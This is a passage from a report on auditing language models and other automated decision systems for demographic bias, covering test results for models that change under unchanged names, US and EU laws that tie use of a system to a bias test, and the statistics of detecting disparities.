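| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €16,950 | 0.47 | GPT-4.1 | €12,966 | 0.37 |
| OpenAI | – | – | – | GPT-5.6 | €24,987 | 0.34 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 | 0.24 | DeepSeek-V4 | €75,055 | 0.77 |
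| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 | 0.23 | Mistral Large 2512 | €19,691 | 0.51 |

The preference appeared in all 16 tests that used this startup pitch. Its size varied widely, and the two measures sometimes disagreed. Mistral's new model had a smaller gap in euros than the old one but more than twice the effect size, because the amounts it gave varied much less. An auditor who reported only one measure could have said that the bias had fallen or that it had more than doubled, depending on the measure.

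DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much money founders received toward whether they received any. The older model funded graduates of the famous universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the newer one funded them 33 points more often. But among funded founders, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An audit of funded founders alone would have shown an improvement.

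The tests of Google's, DeepSeek's and Mistral's old and new models were a year apart, so the change of model might not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's two models ran on the same day in September 2026, and their overall patterns of bias differed. However, the difference in the university preference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Changes under the same name

GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. When Facchini sent it the same prompts again, its pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005 in a joint test of nine effects). In 2025 it had given founders with French names more than those with White American names (effect size 0.30), but in 2026 that difference had vanished. Its penalties for British and Chinese universities, compared with American ones, had also shrunk.

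The evidence is weaker for each change taken alone. None was significant when the analysis treated the 36 names as the independent observations and corrected for testing nine effects. The 2025 records also don't show which model answered, so Facchini had to rely on the program that sent the requests to identify it. Facchini developed the theory about expiring audits after seeing the first two rounds of results.

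Ordinary variation between tests might explain some of the change. GPT-4.1's effect size for the university preference was steady over five weeks in autumn 2026, at 0.37 and then 0.38. But the effect size for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same period, also under an unchanged name. GPT-5.6's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, a change no larger than the variation within one of its tests. The cause makes little difference to a buyer's next decision, because the old audit may no longer apply if the provider changed the model, and one test was not enough if results vary that much by themselves.

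Providers also gave less notice than buyers might expect. OpenAI and Mistral both state that they give six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, but each gave only three months for its model in the study. Anthropic states 60 days, and Google states no minimum for its stable models. None of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a buyer still using the old name could receive answers from a model it had never tested.

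### What a buyer should do after the first audit

One audit cannot justify using a hosted model indefinitely. Facchini recommends choosing a fixed version where the provider offers one, recording which model answered each request, and repeating the audit after any announced change. Some changes are not announced, however, and OpenAI acknowledges that it adjusts its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can affect answers from the same model. Buyers should also test at regular intervals, even if the law accepts an audit for a year.

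This kind of test is quick to repeat; one round of 5,400 requests to Claude took a little over an hour. With that many answers at each date, Facchini could detect a change of about 0.10 in the effect size for education or sex. The smallest detectable change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so with a quarter as many it would be about 0.20. The buyer should save the exact prompts and test every stage of the decision, including who gets money as well as how much.

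A new audit may show that the successor is worse. If the provider has already shut down the old model, the buyer cannot return to the version that passed, so it needs another way to do the work, such as its existing process or a model from another provider. The buyer should test the successor before the shutdown and delay the switch if the result is poor. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can decide for itself when the model changes.

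### Disclosure and evaluation instead of one limit

Raman and colleagues argue against setting one disparity limit for a general-purpose model. A rule that each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's makes sense for a tool that picks job applicants, but it has no clear meaning for a model that people use for thousands of tasks. They propose dividing disclosure and testing duties between model providers and the organisations that deploy the models.

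Providers would study how their choices in training affect bias later and disclose who uses their models. If the same flawed model screens people for jobs, housing and education, nobody can trace one person's repeated rejections to it without knowing where it is used. Organisations that use the models would disclose what they use them for, which groups their users belong to and how they personalise answers. To protect privacy, only auditors or public agencies might see the most sensitive information.

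Raman and colleagues also want tests before and after release, with both artificial and real cases, by people inside and outside the company. Each kind of test reveals something different. Outsiders are more likely to question a company's assumptions, but OpenAI's study of whether its chatbot treated users of different backgrounds differently required private data only the company had. User reports can expose dramatic failures but often miss patterns, such as the near-absence of one group from generated pictures, because no single user sees enough pictures to notice.

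The proposal's main weakness is that information does not stop anyone from using a biased system. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability. British police chiefs had a detailed test result and still restored the more biased setting.

Their objection to a fixed limit is also much weaker once somebody has chosen a use for the model. A company that configures a language model to screen applicants knows what the decision is, whom it affects and which errors hurt them. It can set a disparity limit for that tool and withhold the tool if it exceeds the limit, while the same model remains available for other work. Raman and colleagues accept that rules for a particular field can set such limits. The model's provider is better placed to hold back a function that fails in much the same way for everyone, as Google did with pronouns in Gmail and images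 of people in Gemini.

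## Laws that tie use of a system to a bias test

A law can set a limit on disparity so that the organisation that wants to use a system doesn't choose its own. Five legal instruments from the United States and Europe partly do this: a New York City law, the EU's AI Act, a memorandum that binds US federal agencies, a Colorado law and a court order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Each ties the use of a system to a test or a risk assessment, but none sets a numerical limit on disparity. Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, and the EU has postponed the relevant part of its Act until December 2027 at the earliest.

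| | Systems covered | What the organisation must do | Who can stop use | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Software that plays the main part in hiring or promotion decisions | Commission an independent audit every year and publish it | The city can penalise a missing audit, but not a bad result | In force, with weak enforcement |
| EU AI Act | High-risk uses such as hiring, credit, welfare and policing | Examine the data for bias and test the system before marketing | National authorities | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
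| US federal memorandum | Agencies' own "high-impact" AI | Test the system and assess its impact before use | The agency itself | In force since April 2025, in a revised form |
| Colorado | AI used in important decisions about people | 2024 law: take reasonable care and assess impact. Replacement: give notice, keep records and offer human review | The state attorney general, through the courts | 2024 law repealed, replacement due on 1 January 2027 |
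| Rite Aid order | One company's biometric security systems | Test before use and regularly afterwards | The company must stop if it cannot control the risks, and the regulator can enforce this | In force |

### Disparate impact and the order against enforcing it

American discrimination law applied to biased software before any of these instruments existed. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The Supreme Court first recognised the doctrine in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black than White candidates, and the company could not show that they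 had much to do with the work. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

In a hiring case, the applicant first shows that a practice causes a disparity, often using the four-fifths rule as evidence. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the employer is not liable for the adverse effect, according to Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire*. But the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory practice that would serve it equally well.

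The last step matters most for a system that its developers cannot de-bias. An employer may keep using a necessary tool despite its disparity if no less discriminatory tool works as well. Once somebody finds one that does, the original becomes much harder to defend. The law discourages employers from looking for alternatives, because the applicant has to prove that one exists, and an employer that never looked has no record of one to hand over.

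On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that the doctrine violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment because it pushes organisations to rebalance outcomes along racial lines. The order directs federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include this liability, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025).

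L&E Global's *Does Employer Disparate Impact Liability Still Exist?* (2025) points out that "the maximum degree possible" is more limited than it sounds. A president cannot repeal Title VII, so rejected applicants can still sue employers. But they will have less help from the government, and a single applicant usually lacks the data needed to discover a disparity.

The order has a greater effect outside employment. It also revoked presidential approval of disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those rules, so a patient or suspect depended on federal agencies to enforce them against a hospital or police force. The order directs those agencies to scale back enforcement.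 State laws might fill the gap, but the order also directs the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides them, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

### New York City: an audit without a pass mark

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs or promotions in New York City. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer's main duties, according to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, are to publish the audit's impact ratios on its website and to tell applicants that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses and how to request an alternative. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive.

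An employer can comply with this law whether it publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 or 1. The audit also covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so a tool that rejects nearly all older applicants can have a perfect report. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early effects, calls the audits disparate impact studies because they measure one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups.

A law like this relies on applicants, journalists and regulators to react to the published figures, but few employers have published any. Researchers checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants, according to Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*. Most of the published audits met the four-fifths rule. Other research suggested that many hiring tools do not, so the researchers suspected that employers were publishing good results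 and withholding bad ones. A bad result could help a rejected applicant sue, and a company's lawyers may reasonably fear a lawsuit more than the city's fines, which are at most $1,500 per violation, with each day of use counted as a separate violation.

The other 253 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may use it in a way that isn't covered, because the law applies only to tools that play a predominant role in the decision. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that an employer whose managers play that role can treat itself as exempt. The employer does not have to publish this judgement, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach. State lawmakers have proposed bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue employers and vendors.

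After auditing the city's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The state's auditors found 17 among the same companies, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Waiting for complaints doesn't solve this problem, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the department has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

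Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but they could still mislead. The law lets vendors pool data from many employers, and in the pymetrics records, pooling hid the jobs that failed.

### The EU AI Act: risk that the developer judges acceptable

Besides hiring, the AI Act's high-risk category includes AI for education, credit, welfare benefits, policing and migration, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or has it developed and then markets it or puts it into service. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer.

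Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against any they find. The data must also suit the place and the people the system is meant for. A provider that planned to sell X-ray software in Spain could not easily meet that duty with data from Boston alone. But well-balanced data do not guarantee equal error rates, so meeting these requirements does not replace a bias audit of the finished system.

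Article 9 requires the provider to test the system itself before marketing it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This rule is valuable because it makes the provider decide what counts as a failure before it sees the result. However, the article does not require any of the metrics to compare demographic groups. A provider that had listed discrimination among the system's risks would find it hard to justify leaving out such a comparison, but it would still choose the metric and the disparity limit itself.

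Whatever risk remains after the provider's precautions must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define acceptable, and the provider makes the first judgment. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the phrase through a principle from safety regulation, that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. A provider would then keep reducing a disparity until the burden of further work far outweighed the benefit. This gives good guidance when repairs exist, but if nobody knows how to repair the system, the provider could argue that it already meets the standard, however large the disparity. Safety regulators often avoid this problem by also setting a maximum risk that they will tolerate.

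Article 9 also applies only to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. This is best read as including most disparities that developers cannot remove, because the provider can nearly always warn deployers about them. A literal reading might exempt these disparities, but the article also calls for control measures against "risks that cannot be eliminated", which would make little sense if such risks were exempt.

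Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 lets providers of hiring, credit and welfare systems do this check themselves. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessor unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. If a biometric system for the police needs outside assessment, a public authority does it.

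National authorities can investigate a system that endangers people's fundamental rights and overrule its provider. If an authority finds a breach, Article 79 requires it to order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. If the provider does not act, the authority can ban or restrict the system. Under Article 82, it can also demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. These are the strongest formal powers in any of the five instruments, but an authority needs a reason to investigate before it can use them, and a provider that assesses its own system does not have to publish error rates by group.

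### The postponement and the systems already in use

The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and welfare were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU says technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a fair reason to delay conformity assessments, which are difficult without standards, but a weaker reason to delay the duty to examine data for bias, which developers can do without standards.

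The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties applying. If the developer later rebuilt the tool to reduce a disparity, the change might bring it under the Act. The exemption could therefore discourage developers from making such repairs, which the Act is supposed to promote.

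### Sensitive data for bias tests

An auditor needs to know, or at least estimate well, which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus adds a new Article 4a, which extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. The European Union's example of these other systems is tools that assess applications for public permits and licences, which can also shut some groups out of a service.

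This permission already applies, so providers can prepare for the high-risk duties before those begin. To use it, an organisation must establish that it could not detect and correct bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deployers and providers of lower-risk systems may also use the permission, but Article 4a does not require them to test.

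The ban on sharing seems to prevent an organisation from giving an outside auditor a copy of the data. Amsterdam's arrangement, in which city staff ran the journalists' tests and released only totals, would be safer. A disparity can return after a repair if the model or the applicants change, but an organisation that has deleted its data under the deletion rule must collect sensitive information again for the next audit.

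### US federal agencies: a duty to stop

The rules for the US government's own AI contain the most direct duty to stop using a system. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace these rules to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia, which led to the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, turned these ideas into binding practices in 2024 with *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. If a system affected people's rights, agencies had to check whether it performed significantly differently across demographic groups, and they had to reduce harmful disparities. If they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using the system for decisions.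 Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet the minimum practices or stop using any system that fell short of them.

The Trump administration replaced this memorandum on 3 April 2025 but kept the duty to stop. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as a person's rights, housing, job or health. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so agencies cannot avoid the rules the way New York employers can. They must test the system before using it, write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone who did not work on the system, and monitor the results. If a high-impact use does not meet these requirements, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

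The new memorandum no longer specifically requires agencies to compare a system's performance between groups. It addresses discrimination mainly through the impact assessment, which must describe any data on protected groups and any planned measures against unlawful discrimination. An agency could measure overall accuracy, write a plausible assessment and still not know the system's false positive rate for any group.

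However, the 2025 memorandum requires an agency to compare the expected benefit of the AI with the agency's existing process, and to consider how both using the system and not using it would affect civil rights. Amsterdam did something similar when it measured its caseworkers' past errors.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". British police chiefs, who complained that the stricter setting produced too few leads, could have claimed such an impediment. The agency must publish a summary of every waiver and its justification, which the public can at least challenge. Small, short pilots, which could include a live trial like Amsterdam's, are also exempt from the minimum practices, but the agency must still follow those practices where practicable and let people opt out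 when possible.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met the revised practices. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a person harmed by a system cannot sue to enforce it. Neither memorandum has led to a well-known case of an agency stopping a system because of a disparity, but agencies may drop systems quietly, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how often the rule works.

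### Colorado: a duty of care that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Users also had to manage the risks and assess each system's impact. Whether a company met the duty of care depended on its conduct, so one that tested its system, tried the known repairs and documented the remaining disparity might well have met it even if it then released the system. A company that never tested would have been in a weak position.

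Colorado replaced its law before any court had to decide the limits of reasonable care. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* reports that lawmakers postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged the law in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to worries about overregulation, reinforced by the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's plans for its own delay.

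Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the law as focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law drops the 2024 law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and its compulsory impact assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

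Human review can help someone whose application contains an obvious mistake. It is much less useful against a disparity, because a reviewer who sees one rejected applicant at a time cannot tell that the system rejects one group twice as often as another. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory acts. A vendor that cannot pass these costs to its customers has more reason to test its product.

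### The Rite Aid order

The Rite Aid order binds a single company, unlike the other four instruments. From 2012 to 2020, the chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, sued in December 2023. According to the FTC, the software produced thousands of false matches. Employees who trusted the alerts followed innocent customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police.

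According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or asked its two vendors whether they had. It used poor-quality pictures, trained its staff inadequately and did not track how often matches were wrong. It also did not consider whether errors would fall more heavily on some groups. The software was more likely to produce false matches at stores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than at stores in areas where the largest group was White.

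That comparison is suggestive, but it does not give the error rate for Black or Asian customers. It compares neighbourhoods, and the stores may have differed in other ways, such as camera quality. Better figures were hard to obtain because Rite Aid had not counted its errors. The FTC could base its case on that failure to test without first deciding how large a disparity is too large.

Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and had to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), filed that February, also covers other biometric security systems. Rite Aid must test such a system before using it and regularly afterwards, and must stop using it if the company cannot control the risks to consumers. The FTC's definition includes systems that a person helps to operate,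 so these requirements would still apply if an employee checked each match.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations about face recognition. Alder reports in the HIPAA Journal that the company described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had ended more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. The ban therefore did not take a working system out of use. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the order's later duties are unlikely to be tested.

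The FTC's order does not bind other companies, and its main value is as a warning to them. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya called it a baseline for a good algorithmic fairness programme, according to The Record. But the FTC may now be less willing to bring a similar case. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) explains that the case concerned an unfair business practice. That legal basis does not depend on disparate impact, so the 2025 executive order leaves it intact. However, the executive order directs the FTC and other agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact cases, which makes a complaint centred on racial disparities less likely.

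### Whether the law should set a fixed limit

A fixed limit would have made the most difference in the British police case, where no rule stopped police chiefs from returning to the more biased setting. An organisation that wants to use a system and has already seen its test result is badly placed to decide how much disparity is tolerable. Inspectors would also find it easier to enforce a number than to decide whether a risk is acceptable or whether a company has taken reasonable care.

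A legal limit could improve New York's law as well. Employers there gain little from publishing a bad audit, and doing so may help someone sue them. If employers got some protection from lawsuits when their tool met the limit, they would have a reason to test and publish. The protection would have to be partial because a tool can pass on pooled data and still fail badly for one job.

The first difficulty is choosing which measure of bias to limit. When base rates differ, equalising false positive rates can make flags less reliable for one group. Even with one measure, lawmakers would have to choose whether to limit the ratio between two groups' rates or the difference between them. In the British laboratory test, a lower cut-off reduced the ratio between Black and White women's false positive rates but increased the difference, so a limit on the ratio alone would have pushed police towards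 the more harmful setting.

The White House's objection, that liability for disparities leads organisations to balance outcomes by race, would apply more strongly to a fixed limit. Under disparate-impact law an employer can defend a necessary tool, but a fixed limit would remove that defence. The 1991 law forbids American employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex, so an employer over the limit would have to find a better tool or give the tool up. That would be a real burden, but employers could respond without racial balancing. Pymetrics, for example, looked for models that predicted well with a smaller disparity, and never gave them an applicant's race.

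Developers may also treat a limit as a target. Every pymetrics model was supposed to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 before release, but many later fell below that ratio with real applicants. A limit that applies only to the developer's own test would encourage developers to work on passing that test, so it would need to apply to results after release too.

It would be better to use a numerical limit on bias to decide when an organisation must justify its system. The four-fifths rule already works this way in disparate-impact cases, but usually only after applicants have been rejected and found out why. A law could require the justification before the system is used. A regulator would set the measure and the limit for each kind of use, so lawmakers would not need one number to suit both medical scans and job applications. An organisation whose system exceeded the limit would have to show that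 the system was necessary and that no less discriminatory version would do.

The EU is closest to being able to tie use of a system to a bias test. Its AI Act already requires providers to define their metrics and limits in advance, and lets authorities stop a system. The Act still lacks a limit set by someone other than the provider, which the delayed technical standards could supply for particular uses.

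## How large and how certain a disparity must be to stop a release

A regulator that sets a disparity limit must also decide how sure it has to be that a system is over or under that limit. An audit covers only a sample of people, so its result will differ somewhat from the true disparity among everyone who faces the system. Statistics can help auditors judge whether a large gap in a small test may be due to chance. Even a gap that is certainly real may be too small to matter, depending on how much harm an error does.

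### Whether the disparity is real

Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 5% of the people in group A who have done nothing wrong, and 7% in group B. Auditors who test 500 such people from each group would expect 25 and 35 wrong flags, but another sample could easily give 30 and 30. This variation is sampling error. The usual measure of it, the standard error of the difference, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

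where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people. Here it is about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, and intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in about 95% of samples. If the auditors find exactly 25 and 35 wrong flags, the interval runs from −0.9 to 4.9 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. But it also includes a gap of nearly 5 points, so the test has not shown that the model treats the groups alike.

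The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant result when a disparity of a given size exists. With 500 people per group, the power to detect 5% against 7% is only about 27%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 5% and 7%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 people per group. All of them must be people whom the model should not flag, so the whole test has to be larger. To tell 5% from 6%, auditors would need about 8,100 per group.

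Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Even if these had been split evenly between two groups and none had deserved a flag, the pilot would have had about a 60% chance of missing a difference between flag rates of 5% and 7%. It was large enough to detect a gap like the one between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the original model's first test (26% against 44%), which takes only about 110 people per group.

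The pilot's model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, but that figure alone doesn't establish a real disparity. If there had been 800 applicants of each sex, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points. The observed gap of 2.2 points could then be due to chance, or the true gap could be more than twice as large.

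A wrong formula for sampling error can hide a disparity too. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) examined quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois to test whether local risk acted as a proxy for race. They took local risk from state figures for average losses per insured vehicle. They calculated how strongly risk predicted price, then repeated the calculation with an indicator for neighbourhoods where most residents were not White. If adding the indicator shrinks the effect of risk, then risk was partly standing in for race.

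The standard formula treats the two calculations as independent, although both use the same prices, so it greatly overstates the sampling error. None of the 34 insurers showed a statistically significant change under that formula, but all 34 did under the corrected one. Only 16 of them exceeded 10%, the minimum change that Huang and Hooker had decided was worth acting on.

### Reversing the burden of proof

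An ordinary significance test assumes there is no disparity, and a system passes unless the data show otherwise. This rewards a firm for testing few people. An equivalence test, which drug regulators use to check that a generic medicine works like the original, assumes the disparity is at least as large as the limit, and the firm has to show that it is smaller.

The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Huang and Hooker propose three verdicts. The system passes if the whole interval is within the disparity limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. The table applies this to the invented fraud model, assuming that a small test and a large test each find rates of 5% and 7%.

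| People per group | Ordinary test | 90% interval for the gap | Verdict with a 3-point limit | Verdict with a 1-point limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | Not significant | −0.5 to 4.5 points | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
| 5,000 | Significant | 1.2 to 2.8 points | Pass | Fail |

The firm is more likely to pass the ordinary test if it tests only 500 people, but it must test more to pass the equivalence test with a 3-point limit. Similarly, the British laboratory's test of Idemia's face search software found no significant difference between the false positive rates for Black and White women at a laxer setting, but this did not show that the rates were equal.

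But a fair system can fail for lack of data. If the true rate is 5% in both groups, a firm needs about 900 people per group for an 80% chance of passing with a 3-point limit, and nine times as many with a 1-point limit. A hospital testing a model for a rare disease may never find that many patients.

More data cannot settle what the limit should be. Huang and Hooker also compared prices between neighbourhoods, after adjusting for risk, against two limits from existing rules, the four-fifths ratio and a draft Colorado insurance regulation's limit of 5% of the average premium. All 34 insurers failed at least one of the two tests. The insurer with the smallest gap charged about 9% more in neighbourhoods where most residents were not White. This was well within the four-fifths ratio, but the extra $34 a year exceeded the 5% limit of about $18.50. The quotes were for a single type of driver and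 the analysis had few measures of risk, so the results are more useful for illustrating the method than for proving that any one insurer discriminated.

Huang and Hooker acknowledge that they have not yet based their limits on how much the gaps harm consumers. A regulator could start by counting the people affected. A gap of 2 percentage points means 20 extra wrong flags for every 1,000 people who should not be flagged, or 20,000 for every million. Whether 20 in 1,000 is tolerable depends on whether a wrong flag leads to a letter or an unannounced visit.

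### Many small groups

Testing combined groups, such as Black women, can reveal disparities that broader groups hide, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation, which make 2,520 combinations. If a system treated all of them alike and an auditor tested each at the 5% level, about 126 would appear to show a disparity by chance.

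If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, telling a 5% rate from a 7% rate then requires about 4,200 people per group instead of about 2,200, although the groups are smaller than before. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) uses a less demanding correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. Its proof covers only groups that do not overlap, so it would not cover an audit that tested both Black people and Black women.

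Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the thresholds in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, at least six members of a group of ten must be rejected before the group's treatment counts as significantly worse. If the system rejects 90% overall, as a selective employer's might, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members for the disparity to be significant.

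Ferrara and colleagues also show why auditors should not apply a fixed limit without accounting for sampling error. They split the COMPAS data into training and test sets in 20 ways and checked for gaps of more than 10 percentage points in selection rates. For one small group, the gap exceeded this limit in about half of the splits, but a test that allowed for the group's size never found a violation. For a large group in a set of income data, the fixed limit missed a smaller gap that was statistically clear. They propose instead reporting a violation whenever a gap differs significantly from zero. This accounts for chance but ignores the size of the gap, so with enough data a system would fail because of a trivial gap.

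A clean result is therefore hard to interpret. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) explain in *KAISEN* that the same printed result can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor looked at the wrong inputs, or that the group was too small. They tested their tool for diagnosing causes on artificial patient data in which they knew the cause of every disparity. The tool was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it gave no warning and missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault.

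For very small groups, auditors need other evidence. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends examining how the system reaches its decisions, which inputs it uses, how group membership could affect the outcome, and the organisation's documented practice. Auditors can also sometimes compare two versions of the same case, as the researchers did with teams of triage models. They needed only 120 patients because differences between patients could not affect the comparison.

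### Deciding between repair and more data

Three proposals from 2026 try to turn uncertain results into decisions. The first is Statistical Actionability, which Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, define as how far the evidence justifies intervening in a particular setting. For each audit, their method combines four figures:

- the measured gap
- the estimated probability that the true gap is large enough to act on
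- the width of the confidence interval
- the number of relevant cases in the smaller group.

It then recommends one of four responses: repair the system, collect more data, keep monitoring it, or do nothing. A large gap based on few cases usually leads to more data collection. The organisation decides how much evidence to require based on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

In simulations, where Fan and Wang knew the true disparities, a rule based only on the size of the gap raised false alarms in 37% of cases that needed no action and missed 16% of those that did. Their method reduced these figures to 4% and 5%. However, their overall penalty score fell by only 19%, probably because postponing a decision avoids both kinds of error but carries its own penalty.

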